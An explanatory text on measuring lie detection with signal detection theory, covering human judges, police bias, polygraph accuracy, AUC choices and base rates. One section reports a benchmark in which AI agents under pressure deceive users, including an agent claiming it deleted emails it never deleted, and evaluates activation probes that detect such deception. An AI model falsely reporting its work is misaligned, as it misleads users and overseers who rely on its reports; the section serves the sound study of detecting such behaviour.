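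In the synthetic data, whether a statement is judged a lie depends far more on the statement than on the judge. The estimated average c is about 0.26 and d′ is zero, so an average judge calls an average statement a lie 40% of the time. The judges' intercepts have a standard deviation of only 0.13, so moving one standard deviation either way changes that figure to 35% or 45%. Moving one standard deviation among the statements changes it to 20% or 63%.

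The model also gives more sensible scores to individuals, because each estimate is a compromise between a judge's own answers and the group average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The fourth participant in the synthetic data has a d′ of 1.16 when calculated separately. Real differences between judges have a variance of 0.34², or about 0.12, while chance contributes about 0.40², or 0.16. About 42% of this participant's distance from the average is therefore likely to be real (0.12 out of 0.28), so a better estimate is about 0.5. Shrinkage also gives a finite estimate for a judge with no false alarms.

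The same equation can include experimental conditions. If the researcher adds a term for training, its effect on the intercept is the change in −c, and its effect on the slope is the change in d′. One group of synthetic judges was trained to read emotions, one took a bogus course, and one had no training. Zloteanu and Vuorre find a probability of about 99% that the real course improved d′, and about the same for the bogus one. In a real experiment, this result would suggest that something other than the course content had helped, such as closer attention.

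### Truth bias and the suspicion of police officers

Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, a gap researchers call the veracity effect. The gap follows from truth bias and doesn't prove that truths are easier to judge, since a judge with the same d′ and a c of 0 would show no gap.

Many police officers have experience questioning liars and training in lie detection. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, found that neither affected discriminability, but both appeared to make judges more likely to answer "deceit". They showed recordings of suspects denying a crime to 44 North American investigators and 40 students, half of whom had received training. Each recording had four guilty and four innocent suspects. The investigators were more confident than the students. A review of earlier studies in the same paper found the same pattern.

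The new experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference in ability by itself. Each judge assessed only eight suspects, so chance would give individual d′ scores a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. The difference between 44 investigators and 20 untrained students would have a margin of error of about ±0.5, which is about twice the average d′ of ordinary judges. The conclusion is more credible because it agrees with earlier studies.

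In those recordings, suspicion of lying and suspicion of guilt were the same, because a guilty person who denies a crime is lying. *I’d Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) separated the two by using confessions. Prison inmates described the crime they were serving time for and made up a confession to a crime another inmate had committed. The researchers then played five true and five false confessions, each from a different man, to 57 investigators and 61 students.

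Kassin and colleagues counted a true confession judged true as a hit. Here the false confessions are the lies, so the table shows the study's average rates converted to the convention used for other lie detectors.

| Judges | False confessions called false (H) | True confessions called false (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +0.12 |
| Investigators | 0.33 | 0.36 | −0.09 | +0.40 |

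When judging confessions, the investigators leaned towards "truth" more strongly than the students did. Their bias was towards guilt, so they tended to disbelieve denials and believe confessions. An evaluator who measured c with denials alone would conclude that police officers are suspicious of what people tell them, and would predict the wrong bias for confessions.

In this experiment the investigators also discriminated less well than the students, so the groups differed in more than bias. Investigators with longer service tended to discriminate worse (a correlation of −.35). The comparison between the groups is fairly sound because both judged the same ten confessions. The investigators' d′ of about zero is much less certain, since another ten confessions might have been easier or harder.

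In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants that half of the confessions were true and half were false. This removed the investigators' bias but did not make them more accurate. Telling people the base rate moved their threshold but gave them no better evidence about any particular confession.

### Scoring the liar as well as the judge

Most of this research uses recordings. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reports that only 9% of the studies in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis involved real interaction between the speaker and the judge. In the paper's own experiment, 51 adults played a game in small groups. Everyone first filled in a survey of opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. In each round, one player drew a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, and then argued for a real or pretended opinion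 for about 20 seconds. The others wrote down "truth" or "lie". The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

The players were right 54.1% of the time, and their average d′ was 0.24, the same as the mean in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. They recognised 57.1% of lies but only 51.1% of truths, and they called fewer than half of all statements true. Their average c was −0.09, which is a bias towards "lie" according to the article's formula and results, although the article describes a negative c as a truth bias. Judges in a competitive game with known liars had about the same ability as judges of recordings but the opposite bias.

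Because every player both spoke and judged, Wright and colleagues could also score the speakers. For each speaker, H is the share of their lies that the other players called lies, and F is the share of their truths that the others called lies. A low d′ indicates a good liar, whose lies and truths sound alike. The speaker's c measures credibility, meaning how readily others believe them whether or not they are lying.

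The better lie detectors tended to be better liars. The correlation between a player's d′ as a judge and as a speaker was −0.35, where a lower speaker d′ means that the player's lies were harder to tell from truths. The researchers proposed a "deception-general" ability that helps with both lying and detecting lies, and found it unrelated to intelligence or empathy. With 51 players, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.57 to −0.08, even before allowing for players in the same group judging one another. Levine, a communication researcher, reported in 2016 that he had found no evidence of such an ability.

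Much of the apparent difference between good and bad judges is noise. The judges' d′ scores had a standard deviation of 0.42. In a group of five, each judge heard 40 or 80 statements, depending on how many each player made. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.40 with 40 statements, or 0.28 with 80. The speakers' scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.51.

Bond and DePaulo's second meta-analysis, published in 2008, supports this, finding that judges differ less in ability than in how readily they believe people. Wright and colleagues conclude from it that the result of an encounter depends more on the liar's skill than on the judge's. Hiring the top scorers on a short test will mostly select for luck and for a threshold that happens to suit the test.

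### Language models in the judge's seat

In 2025, Markowitz and Levine reported 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that has since been replaced, judged whether people were lying. It leaned towards "truth" when people talked about their friends, and towards "lie" when an interviewer questioned people about cheating. A model's bias in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its bias in another.

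A user can also change a model's bias by rewording the prompt, and may mistake the change for an improvement. Suppose a model labels 40% of lies and 30% of truths as lies under a neutral prompt, and these figures rise to 80% and 72% when the user tells it to act as a sceptical detective. The model now catches twice as many lies, but d′ has barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.26, while c has moved from +0.39 to −0.71. On equal numbers of lies and truths, accuracy falls from 55% to 54%. A prompt that helped the model use the evidence better would raise the hit rate by more than the change in threshold alone could explain.

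The mixed probit model can test whether a change of prompt affects only a language model's bias. The evaluator gives the language model the same statements under both prompts, which removes most of the variation between speakers from the comparison. The evaluator then adds a term for the prompt to the probit model, as for training in human judges. If the prompt changes the intercept but not the slope, it has changed only the bias.

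Repeated runs of one language model are not separate judges. Some experimenters give the model a different persona each time, such as a young teacher or a retired engineer, but the results are still one model's responses to one set of statements. If that set contains only 20 lies and 20 truths, and these vary as much for the model as they did for the synthetic human judges, d′ still has a margin of ±0.36 however many personas are used. Measuring how well the model detects lies requires more speakers, and drawing conclusions about language models in general requires several models.

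### Judges who never think of lying

Levine's truth-default theory challenges the idea that people compare their evidence with a threshold. According to the theory, people passively believe what they hear and usually don't consider whether it might be false. They start to weigh the evidence only after a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, makes them suspicious enough. A listener who has never considered the possibility of a lie hasn't set any threshold for answering "lie", even a high one.

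This matters for the numbers. Suppose that judges consider lying in a share q of cases and believe the speaker in all the others. Then both observed rates are q times the rates among the cases they considered. Bond and DePaulo's averages, an H of 0.47 and an F of 0.39, fit several versions of this story equally well:

| Share of cases considered (q) | H when considered | F when considered | d′ when considered | c when considered |
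|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 | +0.18 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.58 |

In the last row, when people stop to think, they are twice as good at telling lies from truths as the standard formula implies, and they lean strongly towards "lie". The truth bias comes entirely from the cases they don't stop to think about. One pair of rates can't distinguish these possibilities.

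In a laboratory, though, the experimenter asks judges about every statement, so they have to consider the possibility of a lie. For most published experiments q is probably close to 1, and d′ and c describe the answers reasonably well. The objection is much stronger when someone uses laboratory figures to predict how often people notice lies in everyday conversation, where nobody asks them whether a statement is a lie.

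The psychologist Chris Street disputes the default itself. In *ALIED*, Street (2015) cites experiments in which, when the context suggested lying, people judged statements to be lies as quickly and easily as they judged them to be true. He argues that this should not happen if disbelief always requires an extra step. In other experiments, researchers made people suspicious and found that they gave a similar proportion of "lie" answers whether or not they were also doing a second mental task. Street also objects that the theory's list of triggers is open-ended. Anything that leads to a "lie" answer can count as a trigger, so it is hard to say what result would refute the theory.

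These experiments count against a default that people must work to override. They are weaker evidence against Levine's milder claim that people often don't think about lying, because an experiment on belief gives participants a reason to think about it.

### A few transparent liars

Levine has also proposed that human judges score 54% because a few people are very bad at lying. In his account, almost everyone catches these transparent liars, and judges can only guess about the rest. If so, an average d′ of 0.20 does not describe how detectable any actual lie is.

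This account easily reproduces the average rates. Suppose judges catch every transparent lie and call other lies false as often as they do truths, 39% of the time. If t is the share of lies that are transparent, then 0.47 = t + (1 − t) × 0.39, so t is about 0.13. A very large d′ for about 13% of lies and a d′ of zero for the other 87% therefore produce the same two rates as a small d′ for every lie.

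The two accounts make different predictions about stricter judges. If judges raised their threshold until they accused only 5% of truthful people, the standard model with a d′ of 0.20 predicts that they would catch about 7% of lies. The transparent-liar account predicts 17%, because the obvious lies would still be well above the threshold. If that account is right, an evaluator who extrapolated from the average d′ would greatly underestimate how useful the judges are for a task that requires few false accusations.

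A mixed model helps only if the researcher looks at the individual statements. The version described above assumes that the statements' shifts follow a bell curve, with the same width for lies and truths. A few transparent lies would violate that assumption and show up in a plot as a small group that nearly every judge calls false. Zloteanu and Vuorre include such a plot and argue that this variation is worth studying in its own right. The larger spread that Wright and colleagues found among speakers fits Levine's account, but would also fit a smooth range from bad liars to good ones.

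Even if Levine is right, the average d′ still summarises how well judges did at their chosen threshold on that mixture of liars. It doesn't measure how well they would do against a particular person, or against professional liars, presumably few of whom are transparent.

### Bias as a sensible guess

Street accepts that people are biased towards judging statements true or false but objects to treating this as a fault. In his adaptive lie detector account, judges use information about the statement, such as how much detail it contains or whether the speaker later confesses, and about the situation, such as the belief that most people tell the truth or that salespeople often don't. When they have few useful clues about the statement, they rely more on the situation. Truth bias is then an informed guess, and a police officer's bias towards "lie" comes from the same process with different expectations.

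If one statement in ten in everyday life is a lie, Bond and DePaulo's average judge would be right 60% of the time, whereas someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Because the evidence is so weak, the typical truth bias is too small to maximize accuracy in such a population. In an experiment where half the statements are lies, the bias is unnecessary but barely reduces accuracy.

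Street's predictions also differ from Levine's. If people expect most speakers to lie, Street predicts that they will be biased towards answering "lie" and will become more accurate as the real share of lies rises, whereas a fixed truth default would make them less accurate. He also predicts that bias will matter less when clues are good. In one experiment he cites, people who knew a speaker's motive, which was a perfect clue, were almost always right. When they could also see how the speaker behaved, their accuracy fell to just under 80%. They let a weaker clue interfere with a perfect one, which is hard to call adaptive. Street replies that his account covers how people balance the statement against the situation, not how they choose between two clues about the same statement.

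The second confession experiment by Kassin and colleagues fits his view well. Investigators leaned towards guilt when they knew only that some of the confessions were false, and the bias disappeared when they learned that half were. If the bias had been a fixed habit, this information should have made little difference. The experiment also shows the danger of relying on such information when it may be wrong, since an officer who overestimates how many suspects are guilty will wrongly accuse more innocent people while believing that experience justifies it.

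These points are compatible with measuring c, because signal detection theory describes where a judge's threshold is without explaining why the judge put it there. Street still wants to eliminate truth bias where accuracy matters, by letting judges answer "unsure" instead of making them guess. He cites experiments in which the bias shrank or disappeared when people had that option. Researchers who add it have to report how often judges used it, since a judge who answers only the easy cases will seem to have a higher d′ than one who answers them all.

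## Drawing the ROC curve and choosing a summary number

A judge who can only answer "lie" or "truth" gives the evaluator one pair of rates, which is one point on the ROC curve. An "unsure" option adds a second point, and each additional level of confidence adds another. With enough points, the evaluator can see the shape of the curve instead of assuming it.

### Building a curve from graded answers

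Suppose a judge rates 100 lies and 100 truths on a five-step scale. The data here are invented.

| Rating | Lies | Truths | H if this rating and those above it mean "lie" | F on the same rule | d′ from that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly a lie | 30 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.23 |
| Probably a lie | 30 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.17 |
| Unsure | 20 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Probably the truth | 12 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
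| Certainly the truth | 8 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The evaluator starts with the strictest rule, which counts only "certainly a lie" as an alarm. This rule catches 30 lies and wrongly flags 4 truthful speakers. Counting the top two ratings as alarms catches 60 lies and wrongly flags 18 truthful speakers. The evaluator continues down the table, adding one rating at a time. Five ratings give four useful points, because counting all five as alarms flags every case. A classifier or probe gives nearly every case its own score, so the evaluator can repeat the procedure with each score as the threshold.

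The simplest way to find the AUC is to join the points with straight lines, from the bottom left corner to the top right, and add up the areas of the strips underneath. For example, the second strip runs from F = 0.04 to F = 0.18 at an average height of 0.45, so its area is 0.14 × 0.45 = 0.063. The areas of the five strips add up to 0.77.

Straight lines cut across the bulge of a curve, so this method tends to come out a little low. The alternative is to fit a pair of bell curves that may have different widths. If truths have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while lies have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then

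z(H) = [μ + z(F)] ÷ σ

On a plot of z(H) against z(F), the points should therefore fall on a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. Equal variances give a slope of 1. Here the slope is about 0.85, so the lies' scores are about 1.17 times as spread out as the truths', and μ is about 1.18. This difference in spread makes d′ fall from 1.23 to 0.88 down the table. The AUC is now the area under a standard bell curve to the left of μ ÷ √(1 + σ²), or 0.78.

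With yes-or-no answers, the choice of method matters much more. If this judge had only said "lie" or "truth", using the second rule, the evaluator would have H = 0.60 and F = 0.18. Straight lines through that point give an area of 0.71, which is the balanced accuracy, while the equal-variance model gives 0.80. An AUC calculated from one pair of rates is therefore either the balanced accuracy or an estimate that depends on an assumed model. The National Research Council found that the two methods' results differed by about 0.1 in polygraph studies with one pair of rates, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in studies with two pairs.

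Judges use rating scales differently, so each needs a separate curve. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, which the National Research Council describes, six experienced interpreters rated the polygraph charts of 15 guilty and 15 innocent people on an eight-step scale. At the fifth of the seven cutoffs, the most cautious interpreter would have accused 27% of the innocent people and the most suspicious 76%. Pooling the interpreters' ratings before drawing a curve would understate their ability, as it does with yes-or-no answers.

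### Inconclusive polygraph results

An evaluator can treat a polygraph examiner's verdicts of "deceptive", "inconclusive" and "truthful" as ratings on a three-point scale. The strict rule counts only "deceptive" as an alarm, while the lenient rule also counts "inconclusive".

Suppose that of 100 liars, 60 get "deceptive", 25 "inconclusive" and 15 "truthful", and that of 100 truthful people, 10 get "deceptive", 30 "inconclusive" and 60 "truthful". The strict rule, which counts only "deceptive" as a call of lying, gives a hit rate (H) of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.10. The lenient rule, which also counts "inconclusive", gives an H of 0.85 and an F of 0.40, a second point on the same ROC curve.

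Many researchers instead leave out the inconclusive results and report the percentage correct among the rest. In this example, that gives 120 out of 145, or 83%. With everyone included, the strict rule gets 75% right and the lenient rule 72.5%. The 83% is higher because it excludes the charts that were hardest to read.

An examiner can raise it further by calling more charts inconclusive. The next table assumes an equal-variance test with an AUC of 0.80 and an inconclusive band centred between the two curves.

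| Inconclusive results | Percent correct among the rest | Correct verdicts per 100 people tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 72 |
| 20% | 77% | 62 |
| 50% | 84% | 42 |

The evidence is the same in all three rows. No-opinion rates do differ this much in practice. In nine datasets from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the National Research Council found that examiners gave no opinion in 0 to 50% of tests. The Council chose the AUC partly because such differences between examiners have little effect on it.

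The same problem affects professional standards. The American Polygraph Association, an examiners' body, requires techniques used in investigations to average at least 80% accuracy, with no more than 20% of results inconclusive. If the 80% covers only conclusive results, a technique could pass while classifying 64 of every 100 people correctly. Under the equal-variance model, that technique would have an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for one that reached 80% with no inconclusive results.

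### What the polygraph studies found

The National Research Council used these methods to combine 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 polygraph examinations. Of these, 34 gave two points each on the ROC curve, 17 gave one, and one gave ten. The Council fitted normal curves where it could and used straight lines where a category was empty or the fit was unsatisfactory. It suspected that using normal curves throughout would have raised the median area under the curve by 0.02 or 0.03.

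The median AUC was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91. Under the equal-variance model, an AUC of 0.86 means a d′ of 1.53. Such a test would be right about 78% of the time if its error rate were the same for liars and truthful people. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would catch about 60% of liars.

Individual studies varied far more. At a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%, hit rates ranged from 43% to 100%, and even at 30% they ranged from 64% to 100%. Small samples explain part of this. The median laboratory dataset had 48 people. If half were guilty and the true hit rate was 60%, most measured hit rates would fall between 40% and 80% by chance alone. For a true AUC of 0.86, a standard approximation gives a study of this size a standard error of about 0.055, so the middle half of such studies would fall between about 0.82 and 0.90. Much of the spread in the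 middle half of the actual studies could therefore be chance. The perfect scores are harder to explain this way. Because the error ranges of many studies did not overlap, the Council judged that the studies differed by more than sampling error.

The National Research Council had little success in explaining why results varied between studies. Neither a study's size, its quality nor its source of funding predicted its result. Most of the datasets came from the comparison question test, in which the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the crime with their reactions to questions about other past misdeeds. This test had a median AUC of 0.85 in 37 datasets. The concealed information test, which looks for a reaction to details that only someone involved would recognise, had a median of 0.88 in 13 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer techniques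 did not seem to improve accuracy. Across laboratory and field studies together, the median was 0.94 in the eight datasets from before 1980, 0.86 in those from the 1980s and 0.85 in the most recent 30.

The seven field datasets, with 582 tests of real suspects, had a median AUC of 0.89. The highest, 0.999, came from a doctoral dissertation by the president of a polygraph company, who had developed the version of the test it evaluated. The dissertation reported no errors in 122 tests, seven of which were inconclusive.

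The National Research Council concluded that even the range from 0.81 to 0.91 probably overstates the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, although the results above, taken literally, mean that it works at least as well on real suspects as on volunteers. The confession problem inflates the field results. In the earlier example of selective confessions, the bias alone would raise the AUC from 0.89 to 0.95. Examiners also usually know something about the case before they begin, and one who expects guilt may run the session in a way that produces a guilty chart. Such expectations are often correct, so the chart's measured accuracy can partly reflect what the examiner already knew.

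The laboratory results have a different weakness, which is that they probably overstate accuracy in the field. The Council compared them with early trials of medical tests, which rarely perform as well in ordinary use as in those trials. Developers first try a test on clear-cut cases, with expert staff and well-kept equipment. Ordinary clinics see milder and more complicated cases and handle samples less consistently. Polygraph experiments also use clear-cut cases and better-trained examiners than most field settings have. The comparison does not show how large the drop in accuracy would be, and the effect of higher stakes is also unknown.

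Nearly all these studies concerned a single incident, such as one theft. Employee screening uses vaguer questions, such as whether someone has had any unauthorised foreign contact. The Council thought this could make the test less accurate, because the relevant questions resemble the comparison questions and people may not be sure whether their conduct counts.

### The dispute since 2003

Critics of the comparison question test argued in 2019 that the quality of the research had changed little since the Council's report and that the report's main conclusions still stood. They also accused the test's supporters of misrepresenting the report.

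Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, reached a more favourable view. From 138 datasets, collected using broad inclusion criteria, they concluded that the test can be accurate, that results from experiments generalise, and that publication bias had not distorted the literature. They also found that accuracy tended to be higher when participants were more motivated, which is some evidence against the fear that real stakes would ruin the test. Handler works for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology.

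Their overall effect size, counting inconclusive results, was 0.69, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.79. This number is not an AUC and nobody should compare it directly with the Council's 0.86. According to *Does the Polygraph Work*, an article on a polygraph website, it is a coefficient called r_dec, and the corresponding AUC is 0.91. Those two figures fit together if the coefficient behaves like an ordinary correlation r between lying and the test score. With equal numbers of liars and truthful people and equal variances,

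r = d′ ÷ √(d′² + 4)

An r of 0.69 then gives a d′ of 1.91 and an AUC of 0.91. The Council's median AUC of 0.86 corresponds to an r of 0.61. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the newer AUC of 0.91 implies the test catches about 73% of liars, compared with 60% at the Council's median. The conversion is approximate. As the National Research Council points out, measures based on a correlation change with the base rate and the threshold, so two studies of the same test can produce different values.

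More datasets make the average more precise, but they can't remove a bias that the datasets share. A check for publication bias is designed to detect unpublished studies, so it would not reveal the confession problem. Honts and colleagues themselves discuss limitations of the field research and problems within the profession that lower accuracy in practice. The two sides therefore disagree less about the experimental results than about how far those results can be relied on outside the laboratory. The evidence supports an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.90 for single-incident laboratory tests, but it doesn't yet support an estimate of any precision for real investigations.

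### Three detectors with the same AUC

The AUC averages the hit rate over every possible false-alarm rate, including many that no user would tolerate. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUC but very different hit rates at the false-alarm rates users would accept. The three invented detectors below all have an AUC of 0.90 and normally distributed scores. The scores for truths have a standard deviation of 1 in all three, while the spread of the scores for lies varies.

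| | Lies' SD 0.5 | Lies' SD 1 | Lies' SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 4% | 30% | 61% |
| Hit rate at 10% false alarms | 62% | 70% | 79% |
| Hit rate at 30% false alarms | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Average hit rate from 0 to 10% false alarms | 32% | 53% | 71% |
| d′ measured at 1% false alarms | 0.54 | 1.81 | 2.60 |
| d′ measured at 10% false alarms | 1.58 | 1.81 | 2.07 |
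| A′ measured at 1% false alarms | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| A′ measured at 10% false alarms | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

A detector whose scores for lies are widely spread catches some lies even at a very strict threshold but misses others even at a lenient one. If the scores are tightly bunched, a strict threshold catches almost no lies and a lenient one catches almost all of them. The ROC curves cross, so the detector that performs best at a 1% false-alarm rate performs worst at 30%.

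d′ stays the same at every threshold only in the middle column. The National Research Council preferred the AUC because real curves often lack the symmetry that d′ assumes. The AUC needs no assumption about bell curves when a detector produces a full range of scores. It needs one again when the evaluator has only a point or two and must fill in the rest.

A′ ("A prime") is an older estimate of the area from a single pair of rates. When H is greater than F,

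A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

Like d′, A′ assumes an ROC curve of a particular shape, but the assumption is implicit. Researchers have often described A′ as nonparametric, or free of assumptions, because its formula doesn't include a distribution. But one point can't determine a whole curve. In the Council's example of a test with an AUC of 0.80, the balanced threshold gives an H of 0.725 and an F of 0.275. A curve through that point that bulges upwards along its whole length could have an area anywhere from 0.725 to 0.849. The formula gives 0.81, which isn't the middle of that range. At a strict threshold on the same equal-variance curve, where F is 0.02 and H is 0.19, it gives 0.77, although the area is still 0.80.

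The partial AUC is the area under one stretch of the curve, such as the part with a false-alarm rate below 10%. Its raw value can be confusing because the largest possible area for that stretch is only 0.10. Dividing by the width of the stretch gives the average hit rate shown in the table. The partial AUC leaves out irrelevant thresholds, but the evaluator has to choose where the stretch ends, and an evaluator who has already seen the results can pick the limit that favours a preferred detector.

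The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the easiest measure to interpret and requires no assumption about the rest of the curve. It is also the least stable, because few cases determine the threshold. With 200 truths, a 1% false-alarm rate means two false alarms, so two or three unusual cases can decide where the threshold falls. The measure also doesn't show how performance would change if the threshold later drifted. For a detector with a known use, the most informative report gives the hit rate at the intended false-alarm rate, the number of lies and truths behind it, and the curve itself. The AUC is more useful for comparing detectors before a use has been chosen.

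### An AUC of 0.979 and a hit rate of 19%

A recent test of AI agents shows how much the AUC can leave out. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and its user often sees only the final report. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 477 tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Amazon. Each task put the agent under pressure, such as an order that conflicted with the user's request, a corrupted file or a limit on how often it could look things up. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails.

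Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report with the record of what the agent had done and seen. It labelled a run deceptive if the agent materially misled the user and never corrected it. The labels do not depend on what the agent believed or intended, and an honestly reported failure counts as truthful. The share of runs labelled deceptive ranged from 0% (0 of 472) for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

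Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to recognise the deceptive runs. They fed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose internal activations can be inspected, and applied the probes to those activations rather than to those of the agent that wrote the transcript. A probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest of these. The best probe, for detecting falsification (explicit false claims), had an AUC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini agents, with 37 positives and 295 negatives.

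Under the equal-variance model, that AUC means a d′ of 2.88. The table compares what the model predicts with what Zhang and colleagues found.

| False-alarm rate | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate | Runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 18.9% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 79% | 56.8% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 89% | 100% | 37 of 37 |

With only 37 positives, the hit rates are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 10% to 34% at the strictest threshold and 41% to 71% at the next, and the predicted hit rate is above the interval in both cases. The probe catches fewer lies than predicted at the strict thresholds and more at the lenient one, as would be expected if its scores for lies were tightly bunched.

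Fitting unequal bell curves to the two strictest points puts the mean of the lies 2.10 standard deviations above that of the truths, with a standard deviation of 0.26. On the same scale, the thresholds for 5%, 2% and 1% false alarms are at 1.64, 2.05 and 2.33. The first is below nearly all the lies, the second is close to their average, and the third is above about four-fifths of them. The fit also predicts a hit rate of 96% at 5% false alarms and an AUC of 0.979. Both predictions closely match the actual results, which is a useful check because the fit didn't use them.

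A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the lies are unusually bunched or the truths have an unusually long upper tail. Either way, the top 1% or 2% of honest material scores as high as a typical lie. Someone with access to the scores should read those high-scoring cases first. They may share some harmless feature that raises the probe's score, or they may be mislabeled lies.

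Performance at false-alarm rates below 5% has little effect on the AUC, because that region covers only a twentieth of the graph's width. A detector that caught no lies at false-alarm rates below 5% and every lie at higher rates would still have an AUC of 0.95.

Looking for more kinds of deception reduced detection at low false-alarm rates. A combined detector used three probes, for falsification, concealment (leaving out a known fact) and equivocation (evasive wording), and raised an alarm if any of them did. It had an AUC of 0.943 on 39 positive runs, and caught 18% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, 36% at 2% and 74% at 5%. At 2%, it caught 14 runs, while the falsification probe alone caught 21, probably because the three probes share one false-alarm limit and each therefore needs a higher threshold.

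The rates use different units, which complicates the comparison with the equal-variance model. Zhang and colleagues count hits per run but set the false-alarm rate per "neutral turn", where a turn is one step of a run. Their results table doesn't give a unit for the AUC. The 37 positives and 295 negatives appear to be whole runs, since the combined detector's cases also total 332. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so an honest run offers many chances for a false alarm. If every turn were neutral and the turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean false alarms in 15% of honest runs, and a 2% rate would mean 28%.

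Rates that high are impossible if 0.979 is the AUC for whole runs. Every honest run above the threshold scores higher than every lie below it, so the AUC can be at most 1 − F × (1 − H), where F is the fraction of honest runs flagged and H is the hit rate. F can therefore be at most about 2.6% at a hit rate of 18.9%, and about 4.9% at a hit rate of 56.8%. The false alarms might be concentrated in a few runs, only a few turns in each run might count as neutral, or the AUC might use individual turns as negatives instead of whole runs. The published figures fit the last explanation well, since the area under straight lines through the three points in the table is 0.978.

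Whether the AUC is for runs or for turns makes little difference to the gap. If the neutral turns come from the same honest runs, the share of runs with a false alarm will normally be at least as high as the share of turns, and the equal-variance model predicts even more hits at a higher false-alarm rate. The difference matters much more to a user who reviews whole runs, because a 2% false-alarm rate per turn could mean false alarms in about 2% to 5% of honest runs if the AUC is for runs, and in up to about 28% if it is for turns. Counting how many of the 295 honest runs contain at least one alarm would give the actual share.

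## What an alarm means when lies are rare

Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely the case is to be a lie. That probability depends on the detector's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate of lies.

### From two rates to a predictive value

Suppose a detector examines N cases and a share b of them are lies. It correctly flags b × H × N lies and wrongly flags (1 − b) × F × N truths. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are right:

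PPV = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

Machine-learning researchers call this quantity precision. The National Research Council also uses the false positive index (FPI), the number of false alarms for each correct one:

FPI = (1 − b)F ÷ bH

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by bH gives PPV = 1 ÷ (1 + FPI). With four false alarms for each correct one, 20% of alarms are correct. FPI is easier to read when correct alarms are rare. For example, a fall in PPV from 1% to 0.5%, which looks small, raises the number of false alarms for each correct one from 99 to 199.

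Turning the index upside down gives the odds that an alarm is right:

odds of a lie after an alarm = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [H ÷ F]

The left bracket is the odds of a lie before the test, which depend only on the population. The right bracket is the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the detector and its threshold. With H = 0.80 and F = 0.16, an alarm multiplies the odds by 5. Even odds become 5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 5 to 999, or about 1 in 200.

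### Ten thousand suspects and ten thousand employees

The National Research Council applies this arithmetic to a test with an AUC of 0.90, which it considers higher than polygraphs achieve in the field. It imagines giving the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies.

| | 80% of liars caught | 50% caught | 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
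| **Suspects (5,000 guilty)** | | | |
| Alarms | 4,800 | 2,670 | 1,019 |
| Guilty people among them | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| PPV | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Percent correct | 82% | 73% | 60% |
| **Employees (10 spies)** | | | |
| Alarms | 1,606 | 345 | 41 |
| Spies among them | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| PPV | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Percent correct | 84% | 97% | 99.5% |

At the 80% setting, the test wrongly flags 16% of innocent people in both groups. This produces 800 false alarms and 4,000 correct ones among the suspects, but 1,598 false alarms and eight correct ones among the employees. An employee who fails therefore has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, though a manager who hears that the false-alarm rate is 16% may conclude that the chance is 84%.

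A stricter threshold shortens the list of accused employees from 1,606 to 41, but eight of the ten spies now pass. Percent correct rises from 84% to 99.5% over the same change, because almost everyone tested is innocent and the measure mostly records how few innocent people fail. An examiner who passed everybody without a test would score 99.9%. Among the suspects, the same change in threshold lowers percent correct from 82% to 60%. (The Council's text gives 9,959 correct results for the strictest screening test. That is the number of employees who passed, including the eight spies, and the correct total is 9,953.)

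### Why the base rate outweighs the detector

The National Research Council calculated the false positive index for a range of tests and populations, using the equal-variance normal model. This selection from its results varies the base rate, the AUC and the threshold:

| Base rate | AUC 0.60, 50% caught | AUC 0.90, 50% caught | AUC 0.90, 80% caught | AUC 0.90, 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
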